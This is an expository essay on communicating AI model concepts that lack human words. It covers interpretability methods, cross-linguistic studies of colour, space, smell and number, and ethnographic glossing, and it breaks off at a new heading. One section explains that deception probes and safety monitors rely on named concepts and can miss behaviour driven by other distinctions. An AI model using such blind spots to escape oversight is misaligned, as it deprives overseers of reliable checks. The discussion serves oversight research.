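# Communicating AI model concepts that have no word in human language

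## Concepts, words and what a model represents

A neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples. Programmers choose its structure and training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are good. In the process, the network learns to sort its inputs into categories that nobody wrote down. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find and explain those categories. Many are familiar, such as a place name, a tone of praise or a request that the model ought to refuse. Others may match no word in any language, and perhaps no idea that anyone has had. Such categories are a practical difficulty for overseers, the people or teams using tools who must understand and judge what an AI model is doing, because they do most of this work in words.

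### Activations, features and steering

A network processes an input in stages called layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the input's activation at that layer. Each number is the output of one neuron. In a large language model the list has thousands of entries, which can be treated as coordinates. Just as two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, the list gives the position of a point in a space with one dimension per entry, which researchers call activation space.

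Suppose a layer has only two neurons. It computes (3, 4) for "The sea was blue", (4, −3) for "The invoice was late", and (−4, 3) for "The dog slept". Neither neuron is a good detector of blue, because the first number is highest for the invoice and the second is nearly as high for the dog as for the sea. A direction can do better because it combines both neurons. To measure an activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8), we multiply each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. The sea gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while the invoice and the dog give 0. If the same held over thousands of sentences, researchers would treat the direction as a feature, which is a direction or pattern in activations that they take to be one unit of meaning.

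A good reading does not show that the model uses the direction, so researchers test this by steering, which means changing an activation on purpose to see how the model's behaviour changes. Adding five times the direction to the invoice's activation turns (4, −3) into (7, 1), and the reading for blue rises from 0 to 5. If the model then writes about blue paper or the sea, the direction plays some part in producing its words. If nothing changes, the reading was only a correlation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for both kinds of evidence before they call something a feature. They also warn that straight directions are a useful approximation that does not always hold. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) cite the example of the days of the week, which language models appear to arrange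 in a circle.

The invented layer holds three topics in two neurons. Many researchers think real models also pack far more features into a layer than it has neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition. If so, inspecting neurons one at a time will mostly reveal mixtures of features. To recover the individual features, researchers train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions, D, and rewrites each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them, h ≈ Dz, where z gives the weight of each direction. In its standard form, training minimizes ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. If its list included directions for the sea, the invoice and the dog, a sparse autoencoder could rewrite the steered activation (7, 1) as 5 times the sea direction plus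 5 times the invoice direction, with a weight of zero on the dog direction.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract many interpretable features from a small one-layer language model. The training objective contains no words, so the method produces a numbered list of features, which people or other models label afterwards by reading the inputs that activate each one most. This makes it attractive for finding categories that nobody thought to look for. However, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features add up linearly and that few are active at once. A concept that doesn't fit these assumptions may be split across several features or missed.

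### Having a word and having a concept

English has no everyday single word for the German *übermorgen*, but "the day after tomorrow" captures the meaning completely, and English speakers have no trouble making plans for that day. They kept the concept even though an English word for it, *overmorrow*, fell out of use. Dictionary.com dates the word's brief use to the sixteenth century, and Wiktionary quotes a nineteenth-century translation of Goethe's *Faust* that revived it to translate *übermorgen*.

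Linguists call a concept lexicalized in a language when the language has an established word or fixed phrase for it. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *The mapping between the mental and the public lexicon*, argue that most human concepts have no word, and give the example of uncle-or-aunt. Most people have beliefs and expectations about their parents' siblings, and it is reasonable to suppose that they store these together, although English has only the two narrower words. For Sperber and Wilson, a concept has to be a stable mental structure that a person can use again to recognize new cases and draw conclusions from them, so someone can tell two shades of vermilion apart without having a concept of either. Some concepts may be hard to share. For example, a person may recognize a particular kind of pain each time it returns, and know what it means, without being able to get anyone else to grasp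 it. On their account, how far a concept can be expressed is a matter of degree.

A phrase can stand in for a missing word, but it sometimes communicates the meaning less well. *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication* (Rissman, Liu and Lupyan, 2023) tested this with Chinese and English speakers. The study used ten category words from each language that had no common equivalent in the other. These included the English "beverage", since Chinese has separate words for alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks, and the Chinese *tiáowèipǐn*, roughly "ingredients used to season food while cooking". One participant saw a grid of nine words with three highlighted, such as wine, coffee and juice, and wrote a clue that another participant used to pick out the three. People picked more accurately when their own language had a word for the category, and this advantage came entirely from clues that used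 the word. Having the word made no measurable difference to how similar people judged the items to be. Speakers without the word therefore seem to have seen the items in much the same way, and to have had more trouble only in communicating the category.

Even so, vocabulary is not a good guide to the concepts a mind contains. Malt, Gennari and colleagues (2015) observe in *Where are the concepts?* that, because languages name things so differently, either ordinary concepts depend heavily on language or names are no direct route to them. The same caution applies to AI models, whose concepts also need a definition that does not rely on human thought. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept very broadly, as any property whose value some function of the machine determines. That covers both "the machine refuses to answer" and "neuron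 1383 fires". The definition is arguably too broad, since almost any arbitrary division of a model's internal states would qualify. Pierucci and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call a representation, which must track some regularity across contexts and take part in the model's computation in a reproducible way. Their standard is closer to the ordinary sense of a concept, which is a way of grouping cases that a person or a model actually uses in thinking, acting or computing. A concept in this sense does not need a name, and Barez and colleagues likewise state that concepts "need not admit a natural human description".

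### Describable, teachable and opaque concepts

An unnamed concept is one that a model uses but the overseer's language has no established word for. How serious this gap is depends on what people can do about it.

A concept is *describable* if a phrase, a paragraph or a formula in existing terms can capture it. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature that becomes active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. English has no word for such sums, but a short phrase describes them. The feature is also active in less obvious places. In one table of astronomical measurements, an observation starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, so the model has to predict an end time of minute 45. A description that includes such cases is slightly longer but can still be written in plain English.

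A *teachable* concept is one that people can learn from examples although no available description captures it. The best-known cases come from AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from its activations, turned them into chess puzzles and gave the puzzles to four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's own moves in example positions, the grandmasters found moves of that kind more often than before. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece on h5 with the rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. A commentator can explain that plan for that position, but the concept is what such positions have in common. Schut and colleagues chose to teach it through positions and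 moves, relying on the players' ability to generalize, to avoid having to invent a language for it first.

An *opaque* concept is one that people can locate and measure but so far can neither describe nor learn. They have only a designation for it, such as "neuron 1383", which picks out the internal structure by its location, its coordinates or a test procedure without explaining what it means. Firm examples of opaque concepts are harder to give. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest the idea behind move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished experts and AlphaGo won, but Hewitt and colleagues think nobody has yet understood the general concept that prompted the move. This concept is only a candidate, because they infer it from the move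 and do not identify an activation pattern behind it.

A concept can move from one of these grades to another without any change in the model. Before the grandmasters' lessons, the AlphaZero concepts were vectors that researchers could compute but no human player had learned. Afterwards they were teachable, at least to those four grandmasters, each of whom had held a world championship title. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because the concepts were more likely to be just within their reach, so the result is weak evidence of what a club player could learn. A teachable concept may later become describable. Chess players developed words like "fork" and "pin" through many shared games and discussions, and a beginner today can learn either concept from a sentence.

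### Machine concepts and human concepts

Researchers often draw what a machine represents (M) and what humans represent (H) as two overlapping circles. The picture goes back to the interpretability researcher Been Kim, whose 2022 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Beyond interpretability*, set the goal of a language through which people could learn from AI. Schut and colleagues used the circles to state their hypothesis that M − H, the part of M outside H, contains chess knowledge and that people can learn some of it, which would enlarge H. Hewitt and colleagues use the same circles to argue for coining new words for machine concepts. They add that even the overlap is less shared than it looks, because they expect a model's notion of sentiment or good code to differ from the human one on close inspection.

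Pierucci and colleagues use the same letters differently. Their H is the part of M containing the model's concepts that people can adequately relate to their own. They call the rest of M the "xeno-semantic space", or X. Unlike Kim's scheme, theirs does not include human ideas that the model lacks.

| Concepts | Hewitt and colleagues, after Kim | Pierucci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses them and people can interpret them | M ∩ H | H |
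| The model uses them and people lack them | M − H | X |
| People have them and the model lacks them | H − M | outside the picture |

Both versions define the boundary by concepts, not words, so *übermorgen* is well inside H for an English speaker, and a concept that can be described may be too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi further divide M − H into concepts that people can come to understand with effort, translation or a good explanation, and alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation but are fundamentally beyond human comprehension. "Opaque" is a weaker term than "alien" because it means only that nobody has understood the concept so far. The existence of alien concepts is an open conjecture.

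A mathematical argument suggests that many concepts lie outside H. Pierucci and colleagues treat a property of a model's internal state as the set of states that have it. Finite descriptions, whether in words, formulas or code, can be listed one by one, so there are only countably many. If there are infinitely many states, the sets of states are uncountable by Cantor's theorem, so some properties have no finite description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, and hence 2^N properties. Each of these has a description in principle, but most of the descriptions would be impractically long. The argument is sound but establishes little, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all of these properties are arbitrary sets that no model uses, and experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model relies on any that people cannot interpret. Language models learn mostly from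 human writing, so the overlap between their concepts and H should be large.

The evidence is more direct for chess. Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on human games, and found that those from its own games spanned more dimensions. The positions in the human games were more varied, so variety in the inputs does not explain the difference. The result suggests that AlphaZero uses distinctions in its own play that human play does not involve.

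### Why overseers cannot rely on words alone

Most tools for examining a model require researchers to name a concept first. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that predicts human-supplied labels from a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect examples they regard as honest or deceptive and look for a direction in the activations that separates them. Monitors and safety tests also target named concepts, such as deception, harmful intent, manipulation and power seeking. If a model's behaviour depends on some other distinction, a deception probe will at best detect the part that overlaps with deception. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review of open problems, warned that relying on human concepts may keep researchers from finding the concepts that best explain a model.

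Interpretability research has mostly found familiar concepts inside models, but this is only weak evidence that models lack unfamiliar ones, and it is no evidence that unfamiliar ones are common. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a huge universe has shown no sign of other civilizations, and attribute much of the lack of unfamiliar findings to the way people have searched. Even when researchers use an unsupervised method, they commonly judge the results by whether someone can attach a sensible label. Barez and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe the study of concepts that are important in a model but fit no human category as underexplored. Finding out how common such concepts are requires search procedures that start from the model's own structure and leave naming until later.

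A word can mislead even when it seems to fit. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and the neuron became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues prefer to write "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that this is the machine's category and probably differs from the human one in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. An overseer who reads the plain label will expect the neuron to match the human concept of sentiment on untested texts, and will have no particular reason to check.

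## How languages divide the same domain differently

The label "sentiment neuron" can mislead in the same way as a roughly correct translation. In Himba, a language of Namibia, the word *serandu* could be translated as "red", but *Colour in Translation*, a paper on colour naming across languages, points out that it also covers the colours English speakers call pink. Someone who learned the word from a fire engine and took it to mean "red" would wrongly think it didn't apply to a pink shirt. Linguists and psychologists have measured such mismatches for more than half a century and, unlike researchers studying a neural network, they can question the people who use the categories. Their results give some idea of how much vocabularies can differ and what people lose when they lack a word.

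### Mapping the colour words of 110 languages

Comparing vocabularies requires a fixed reference, so researchers show speakers of each language the same set of samples. They record the name each speaker gives each sample, chart the boundaries between names, and compare the charts.

The anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay made this approach famous with *Basic Color Terms* (1969), a study of 20 languages. They used 329 chips from the Munsell system, which orders colours by hue, lightness and saturation. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus nine shades from black through grey to white. According to Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*, the interviewer first put the chips away and asked questions to find the language's basic colour terms, the smallest set of simple words the speaker could use to name any colour. The interviewer then laid a clear acetate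 sheet over the board of chips, and for each term, the speaker marked in grease pencil every chip it could name. The speaker also pointed out the best example of each term.

Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic colour terms from eleven universal categories and add them in a partly fixed order. On their account, a language with only two terms has one for white, red and yellow and another for black, green and blue. A third term separates red and yellow from white, and words for brown, pink, purple, orange and grey are added late.

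Anthropologists objected at once, because Berlin and Kay had sometimes questioned only one speaker of a language, every speaker also knew English, and the interviews took place around San Francisco. The World Color Survey, which began in 1976, was meant to correct these problems. Linguist-missionaries of SIL International collected data in the field on 110 unwritten languages from 45 families, interviewing an average of 24 speakers per language, or roughly 2,600 people in all. They showed each speaker 330 color chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asked for a short name for each. After working out the basic color terms from these answers, they showed the full board of chips and asked for the best examples of each term.

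Charts still need interpretation, and the anthropologist John Lucy complained that in this tradition the investigator decides which colour a foreign category counts as. Statistical tests avoid much of this problem. In one, Kay and the cognitive scientist Terry Regier reduced each colour word to a single point, the average position of the chips that speakers gave that name. They then made 1,000 scrambled versions of the survey, each time rotating every language's map around the circle of hues by a random angle. This preserves the shape of each vocabulary but removes any alignment between different languages' categories. The real points clustered more tightly than those in any scrambled version. Speakers' best examples clustered more tightly still, close to the ones English speakers choose.

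Kay is not neutral, but Kay and Cook also report evidence on the other side, including a small number of surveyed languages that break the general pattern. Speakers of the same language also usually differ in which of a few globally recurring naming patterns they follow. In *The color communication game*, Brown and Lindsey (2023) studied how such differences affect communication. In 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers, one partner named a colour sample and the other guessed which sample it was. The guesses showed that people understood the colours in categories, even when the analysis ignored the names.

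### The trade-off between simplicity and precision

A larger vocabulary lets speakers be more precise but is harder to learn and use. Several researchers think this trade-off explains why colour vocabularies vary so much yet follow similar patterns.

An early version came from Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal, in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (2007). As *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* explains, their measure scores a vocabulary highly if similar colours share a word and dissimilar colours do not. For a given number of words, the best-scoring artificial vocabularies looked much like real ones. However, Regier and his co-workers tested only vocabularies of up to six words. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* applied the same measure to the eleven categories common in industrialized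 societies, and the results were unsatisfactory. The measure also takes the number of words as given, so it cannot explain why some languages have more colour words than others.

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) puts both sides of the trade-off into one formula. It measures information in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose a speaker wants to indicate one of eight equally likely shades. The listener needs 3 bits to identify it, because halving eight shades three times leaves one. If the language has two colour words that cover four shades each, a word carries 1 bit and leaves 2 bits unresolved. With four words that cover two shades each, a word carries 2 bits and leaves 1. With eight words, a word carries all 3 bits, but speakers have to learn eight words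 and choose between them.

Let M be the meaning the speaker has in mind, W the word, and Y the particular colour. An efficient way of naming colours is one that minimizes

I(M; W) − β I(Y; W)

over all possible naming habits q(w|m), the probabilities with which speakers use each word for each meaning. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, or how much detail about the speaker's meaning the choice of word preserves. The second is its accuracy, or how much the word tells the listener about the colour. The number β sets the value of accuracy relative to complexity. If β is 1 or less, nothing beats a single word for everything. As β grows without limit, every shade gets its own word.

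If each of the eight meanings identified its shade with certainty, complexity and accuracy would always be equal, and for any β above 1 the best choice would be eight words. Smaller vocabularies become worthwhile because similar shades are hard to tell apart. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore treat a meaning as a probability distribution centred on one colour chip and spreading to its neighbours. A crude version divides the eight shades into four pairs of neighbours, and each meaning assigns probability ¾ to one shade and ¼ to its partner.

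| Number of words | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy with sharp meanings (bits) | Accuracy with blurred meanings (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 2.19 |

Going from four words to eight now adds one bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so the eight-word vocabulary scores better only if β is above about 5.3.

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the formula to the 110 survey languages and American English. For each language, they found the β at which it came closest to the theoretical best and measured how far it still fell short. The average shortfall was 0.18, against 0.70 under a rival account that measured complexity by counting common colour words. The ideal vocabularies also resembled the real ones, with an average dissimilarity of 0.18, against 0.47 for the rival account. As β rises, the ideal vocabulary gains new categories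 in sudden steps, much as Berlin and Kay proposed that languages add words. The fuller version of the work, *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, concludes that small changes in β account for much of the variation between languages.

The fit is less independent than it appears from these figures, because the researchers used the naming data to estimate how often people want to mention each colour, and the model relies on that estimate. They did check the result on languages left out of the estimate. If the account is even roughly right, a language often lacks a word because its speakers have too little need for it. People who use one word for green and blue may see the difference well but have little need to mention it.

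Neural networks that have to communicate can develop colour vocabularies similar to human ones. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game, and the resulting names had nearly the same balance of accuracy and complexity as human colour names. This result depended on the networks having to use discrete symbols. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) got more human-like results from networks that both communicated and passed their vocabulary on to new learners than from networks that did only one of these. Inside a single network, layers pass on continuous numbers instead of discrete symbols, and no new learner has to pick up a vocabulary. These experiments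 therefore give little reason to expect a model's internal categories to have the same boundaries as human words.

### Seeing a boundary without a word for it

Universalists hold that all people share a set of basic colour categories, but that languages differ in how many they name. The strongest relativists hold that languages divide the spectrum arbitrarily and that these divisions shape how people perceive and remember colours. The World Color Survey is good evidence against arbitrary division. However, it recorded only colour names and the best examples of each, so it cannot settle whether a language's colour boundaries affect its speakers' perception or memory.

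Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, tested whether colour vocabulary affects judgement and memory by comparing English speakers with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. Berinmo has no boundary between green and blue, but it has one that English lacks, between *nol* (roughly green) and *wor* (roughly yellow). In one task, participants saw three coloured samples and chose the two most alike. Both groups tended to pair samples that shared a name at the boundaries of their own language, but not at those of the other language. Vocabulary also affected which pale, unsaturated colours people recognized later, and the supposedly universal best examples of colours were no easier to remember once the researchers had corrected for bias in people's answers.

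These results are compatible with much of what universalists say. Kay and Cook report that, on closer analysis, Berinmo naming fits the general pattern, and a language can share its best examples with others but have different boundaries. The psychologist Steven Pinker also pointed out a weakness in similarity tasks of this kind. Someone who sees three similar samples and can't tell which two to choose may just choose by name.

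Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, avoided this by using a task with a right answer. Russian has no general word for blue, so its speakers must choose between *goluboy*, for lighter blues, and *siniy*, for darker ones. The analysis covered 21 Russian and 21 English speakers, who saw sets of three blue squares drawn from 20 shades. They pressed a key to show which of the two lower squares exactly matched the upper one. In some blocks they also silently rehearsed a string of digits, which occupies the inner voice, and in others they kept a spatial pattern in mind.

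When the shades were close, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds if the two lower squares fell on opposite sides of the *goluboy*–*siniy* boundary and 1,288 if they fell on the same side. This advantage remained during the spatial task (1,162 against 1,270) but disappeared during the digit task (1,325 against 1,260). English speakers showed no advantage in any condition. Winawer and colleagues concluded that the Russian words affect the comparison while people are making it. If the words had permanently changed the speakers' vision, the advantage should have remained during the digit task too.

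The English speakers' results matter at least as much for the question of unnamed concepts. They picked the matching square about 96 per cent of the time, so they could see the differences. When asked to sort the shades into light blue and dark blue, they put the dividing line at 8.6 on the scale of 20 shades, almost exactly where the Russian speakers had put theirs (8.7). English speakers can therefore describe the Russian distinction, using two words for each category.

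The speed advantage may not be real. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, point out that the 2007 experiment had only four trials for each pair of colours. People also respond more slowly to dark blues, which could look like a boundary effect in a group that is slow overall, as the Russian speakers were. In a new experiment with 40 trials per pair, 17 Russian speakers were no faster across the boundary than within a category, and neither were 18 controls. Most of these Russian speakers had learned a Baltic language in early childhood, so the researchers ran a second experiment in Moscow with people who knew only Russian or had learned English late. These participants were faster across the boundary between *goluboy* and green, but not across the boundary between the two blues. In the first of the two new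 experiments, though, the Russian speakers switched from one blue to the other more sharply than the controls when they sorted shades by name.

Evidence from Greek, which also has two words for blue, points the other way. In a 2009 abstract reproduced in Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again*, Guillaume Thierry, Panos Athanasopoulos and colleagues report that brain recordings showed better and faster discrimination in Greek speakers. Together, these experiments suggest that colour words have at most a small effect on perception, and that any effect depends heavily on the task.

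### Left and right, uphill and downhill

Languages differ more in how their speakers describe space. An English speaker might say that a cup is to the left of a plate. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use compass directions even for objects as small as these, and speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, use words for uphill and downhill that follow the general slope of their land. The linguist Stephen Levinson calls such descriptions absolute because they stay the same when the speaker turns around.

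In the best-known experiment, which Levinson discusses in *Space in Language and Cognition* (2003), a participant memorizes a row of toy animals on one table, turns 180 degrees to a second table and rebuilds the row. Suppose the animals on the first table faced left, which was north. At the second table, a participant who remembers "left" will make them face left, which is now south, while one who remembers "north" will make them face right. Dutch speakers mostly preserved left and right, whereas Tzeltal speakers mostly preserved the absolute direction.

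In *Turning the Tables* (2002), Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman objected that the groups differed in many ways besides language, including the surroundings in which they were tested. They gave the same task to American students and found that the answers depended on the landmarks available. With the blinds down, the students preserved left and right, but a conspicuous toy on each table could lead them to preserve the absolute direction instead. Levinson and his colleagues replied that the toy changed the task, since students could line the animals up with it without considering compass directions.

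The instruction to make the row "the same" also has two reasonable interpretations. In *Spatial Reasoning in Tenejapan Mayans* (2011), Li, Linda Abarbanell and colleagues gave Tzeltal speakers problems with only one correct answer. The participants easily solved problems that required a body-centred frame like left and right, and were generally more reliable on these than on problems that suited their own language's system. People's language may therefore predict which of two valid solutions they choose, without limiting which solutions they can find.

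### Smells that English speakers struggle to name

The drawback of lacking a word is easier to see in communication. English speakers have few words for smells themselves and usually name a source, as in "like a banana". The Jahai, hunter-gatherers in the mountain rainforest of the Malay Peninsula, have more than a dozen smell verbs that do not name a source. One, *pʔus*, describes the smell of old dwellings, mushrooms and stale food.

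Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, asked ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age to name 12 smells from scratch cards and 80 colour chips. They measured agreement with Simpson's index,

D = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1),

where N is the total number of answers for a sample, n is the number of answers that used a particular name, and the sum runs over all the names. If ten people all give the same name, D is 1, and if they all give different names it is 0. If five say "musty" and five say "sweet", it is 40/90, or about 0.44.

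Jahai speakers agreed as much on how to describe smells as on how to describe colours, and their descriptions of both averaged about five letters. English speakers agreed far less about smells than about colours, and their descriptions averaged 66 letters for smells and 14 for colours. One American, given cinnamon to smell, complained that he couldn't get the word and eventually named a brand of chewing gum. Familiarity cannot explain the difference, because the smells were familiar to the Americans and not to the Jahai. The Jahai were not better at naming in general either, since English speakers agreed more about colours than Jahai speakers did.

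The samples were small, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of having smell words from the effect of a way of life in which smells matter. It also measured naming and did not test whether Jahai speakers tell smells apart better. However, the British Psychological Society describes research by Ewelina Wnuk and Majid that found a similarly rich smell vocabulary among the Maniq. The Jahai results also agree with Rissman and colleagues' finding that a missing word hampers communication.

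### Matching quantities without number words

Number is the hardest case for the view that people can have a concept without a word for it. The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, have three quantity words that earlier researchers had translated as "one", "two" and "many". *Number as a cognitive technology* (Frank, Everett and colleagues, 2008) tested these translations with spools of thread. When the researchers began with one spool and added more, all six participants used *hói* for one spool. When the researchers began with ten and took spools away, four other participants used *hói* for as many as six. A word for "one", or even "roughly one", should not apply to six spools, and Frank and colleagues concluded that *hói* means something closer to "few" or "fewer". If so, the Pirahã have no word for any exact quantity.

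The researchers then asked 14 adults to put out as many balloons as there were spools, in five versions of the task. Nine of the 14 also did the version with a cup.

| Arrangement of the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an even row facing the participant | 54 of 56 |
| In a row with irregular gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a row, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
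| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

In the two easiest versions, participants could match a balloon to each spool without knowing how many there were. Their near-perfect scores suggest that they understood that the quantities had to match exactly. In the other versions, they had to keep track of the quantity across time or space, and their errors grew with the number of spools, as they do when people estimate. Frank and colleagues therefore describe number words as a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of exact quantities, and reject the idea that the words create the concept. *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, a follow-up by Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008), supports this view, since English speakers who were unable to count performed the matching tasks much as the Pirahã did.

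The near-perfect scores are in dispute. The psychologist Peter Gordon had earlier found errors even in the simplest task, which Frank and colleagues attribute to his use of batteries that could roll on an uneven surface. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* records doubts from two leading researchers on numerical thinking, Stanislas Dehaene and Elizabeth Spelke. Spelke suspected experimental bias. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora repeated the simplest task and reported in *Quantity Recognition Among Speakers of an Anumeric Language* (2012) that Pirahã speakers could not consistently match quantities above three. They thought Frank and colleagues had probably found better scores because Madora had earlier taught newly coined number words in the village where they worked. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, a review of the three sets of experiments, concludes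 that language plays a fundamental role in recognizing exact quantities above three.

Researchers disagree about whether the Pirahã had the concept of exact quantity before they had words for it, but they agree that people without number words lose track of an exact quantity once they can no longer match the objects one to one. Similarly, an overseer may be able to sort cases correctly by an unnamed concept while the examples are on the screen, but be much less able to remember the distinction the next day or pass it on to a colleague.

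## How ethnographers explain a category that has no equivalent

Ethnographers live among a people, learn to use its categories and explain them to readers who have never needed them. The simplest tool is a gloss, an explanation of a foreign term in words the reader already knows. When a category has no equivalent, a short gloss will usually be partly wrong. Anthropologists and linguists have developed several better methods, and their criticisms of one another's work show where each tends to fail.

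### Building up a word through incidents

The Azande of central Africa attributed many misfortunes to *mangu*, which E. E. Evans-Pritchard translated as "witchcraft" in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The English word suggests something eerie and rare, but the Azande found witchcraft ordinary and annoying, so Evans-Pritchard had to teach his readers a new meaning for a word they already knew. In the chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, he does this mainly by describing incidents.

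A Zande boy knocked his foot against a stump in a path, and the cut festered. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed that the stump had grown naturally, but he said that he had been watching for stumps, as every Zande does, and that most cuts heal quickly. He believed witchcraft explained why he had missed this stump and why this cut had stayed open. A man who burnt down his hut by holding up a handful of lit straw to inspect his beer, as hundreds of people did every year without harm, also blamed witchcraft. So did an expert carver whose bowls occasionally split.

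The best-known case is a granary that collapses and injures the people sitting beneath it. The Azande know that termites eat the supports and that people sit there for shade. An English speaker who knows why the granary fell and why people were under it calls the timing a coincidence and looks no further. The Azande also ask why it fell on these people at this moment, and they answer that it was witchcraft. They explain this with a metaphor from hunting, in which the man who plunges the second spear into an animal shares the meat with the man who speared it first. If an elephant kills someone, the elephant is the first spear and witchcraft is the *umbaga*, the second.

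Cases where witchcraft does not apply are just as informative. Nobody can excuse lying, theft or adultery by claiming to have been bewitched. Evans-Pritchard heard this excuse only once, from a man who had lied to him, and everyone present laughed. People don't blame witchcraft when a woman burns her porridge, and if a cracked pot turns out to have a pebble in the clay, they blame the potter's carelessness. Given enough examples of what does and doesn't count as witchcraft, a reader can make a fair guess about a new case.

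Evans-Pritchard learned the concept in much the same way, and eventually applied it as spontaneously as his neighbours did. He found that asking a Zande for a general account of witchcraft was no use because the subject was too vague and too large, so he had to extract the principle from dozens of situations. An outsider, at least, could therefore learn *mangu* before being able to describe it, and even Evans-Pritchard's eventual description is incomplete without the related concepts. In an earlier paper, *Witchcraft* (1935), he argued that witchcraft, magic, oracles and witch-doctors are meaningless in isolation from one another. The Azande care about witchcraft because, unlike termites and buffaloes, which are also causes, it comes from a person whom an oracle can identify and the victim's family can confront. Saying only that witchcraft "explains coincidences" leaves this out.

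The account may also be too tidy. Peter Geschiere reread the book after 55 years and still admired its clarity, but he was struck by how orderly Zande witchcraft seemed in it, whereas recent studies of witchcraft emphasize uncertainty and disorder. He connects this with the fact that anthropologists at the time wanted to show, against Western prejudice, that other cultures had their own coherence. In *Witchcraft, disputes, and trials among the Azande (2014–2016)*, Braak reports that *mangu* has since disappeared among the Azande of South Sudan, while other kinds of witchcraft and magic, called *ngua*, keep arising.

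In *Knowledge and Passion* (1980), her study of the Ilongot of the northern Philippines, Michelle Rosaldo kept the Ilongot word *liget* in her English text. She glossed it as something like anger, energy and passion, and then showed how it is used. Insults and envy provoke *liget*, and it can drive a man to kill. It also gets people to work hard in their gardens, and chili peppers and storms have it. Neither "anger" nor "energy" alone would cover all of these uses.

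Even many examples may not be enough to explain a category. Older Ilongot men told the anthropologist Renato Rosaldo that rage born of grief made them want to take heads. He found this too simple and looked for a deeper reason. When he suggested that one death cancels another, an Ilongot man replied that somebody might think so, but Ilongots did not. Rosaldo wrote in *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage* that he had understood the older men's words but began to grasp their force only fourteen years after first recording them, when his wife, Michelle, died in a fall and he felt such rage himself.

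A borrowed word can also acquire a new meaning in the language that borrows it. Scholars of religion took *mana* from the languages of the Pacific and came to use it for an invisible power that people and objects contain, rather like an electric charge. In *Rethinking Mana* (1984), Roger Keesing drew on the word's grammar across these languages and his fieldwork among the Kwaio of the Solomon Islands to argue that *mana* is mostly a verb meaning to be effective or to succeed. A magic stone is *mana* if the garden grows. The noun means something like "effectiveness", which English speakers don't think of as a substance inside an effective person. Keesing allowed that chiefs and priests in parts of Polynesia had developed ideas closer to the scholars' version, so the error lay partly in applying those ideas everywhere. A phrase like "the model's deception feature" carries a similar risk, because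 readers may imagine a thing stored inside the model when the evidence may only be a pattern in how it responds.

### Breaking a term into contrasts

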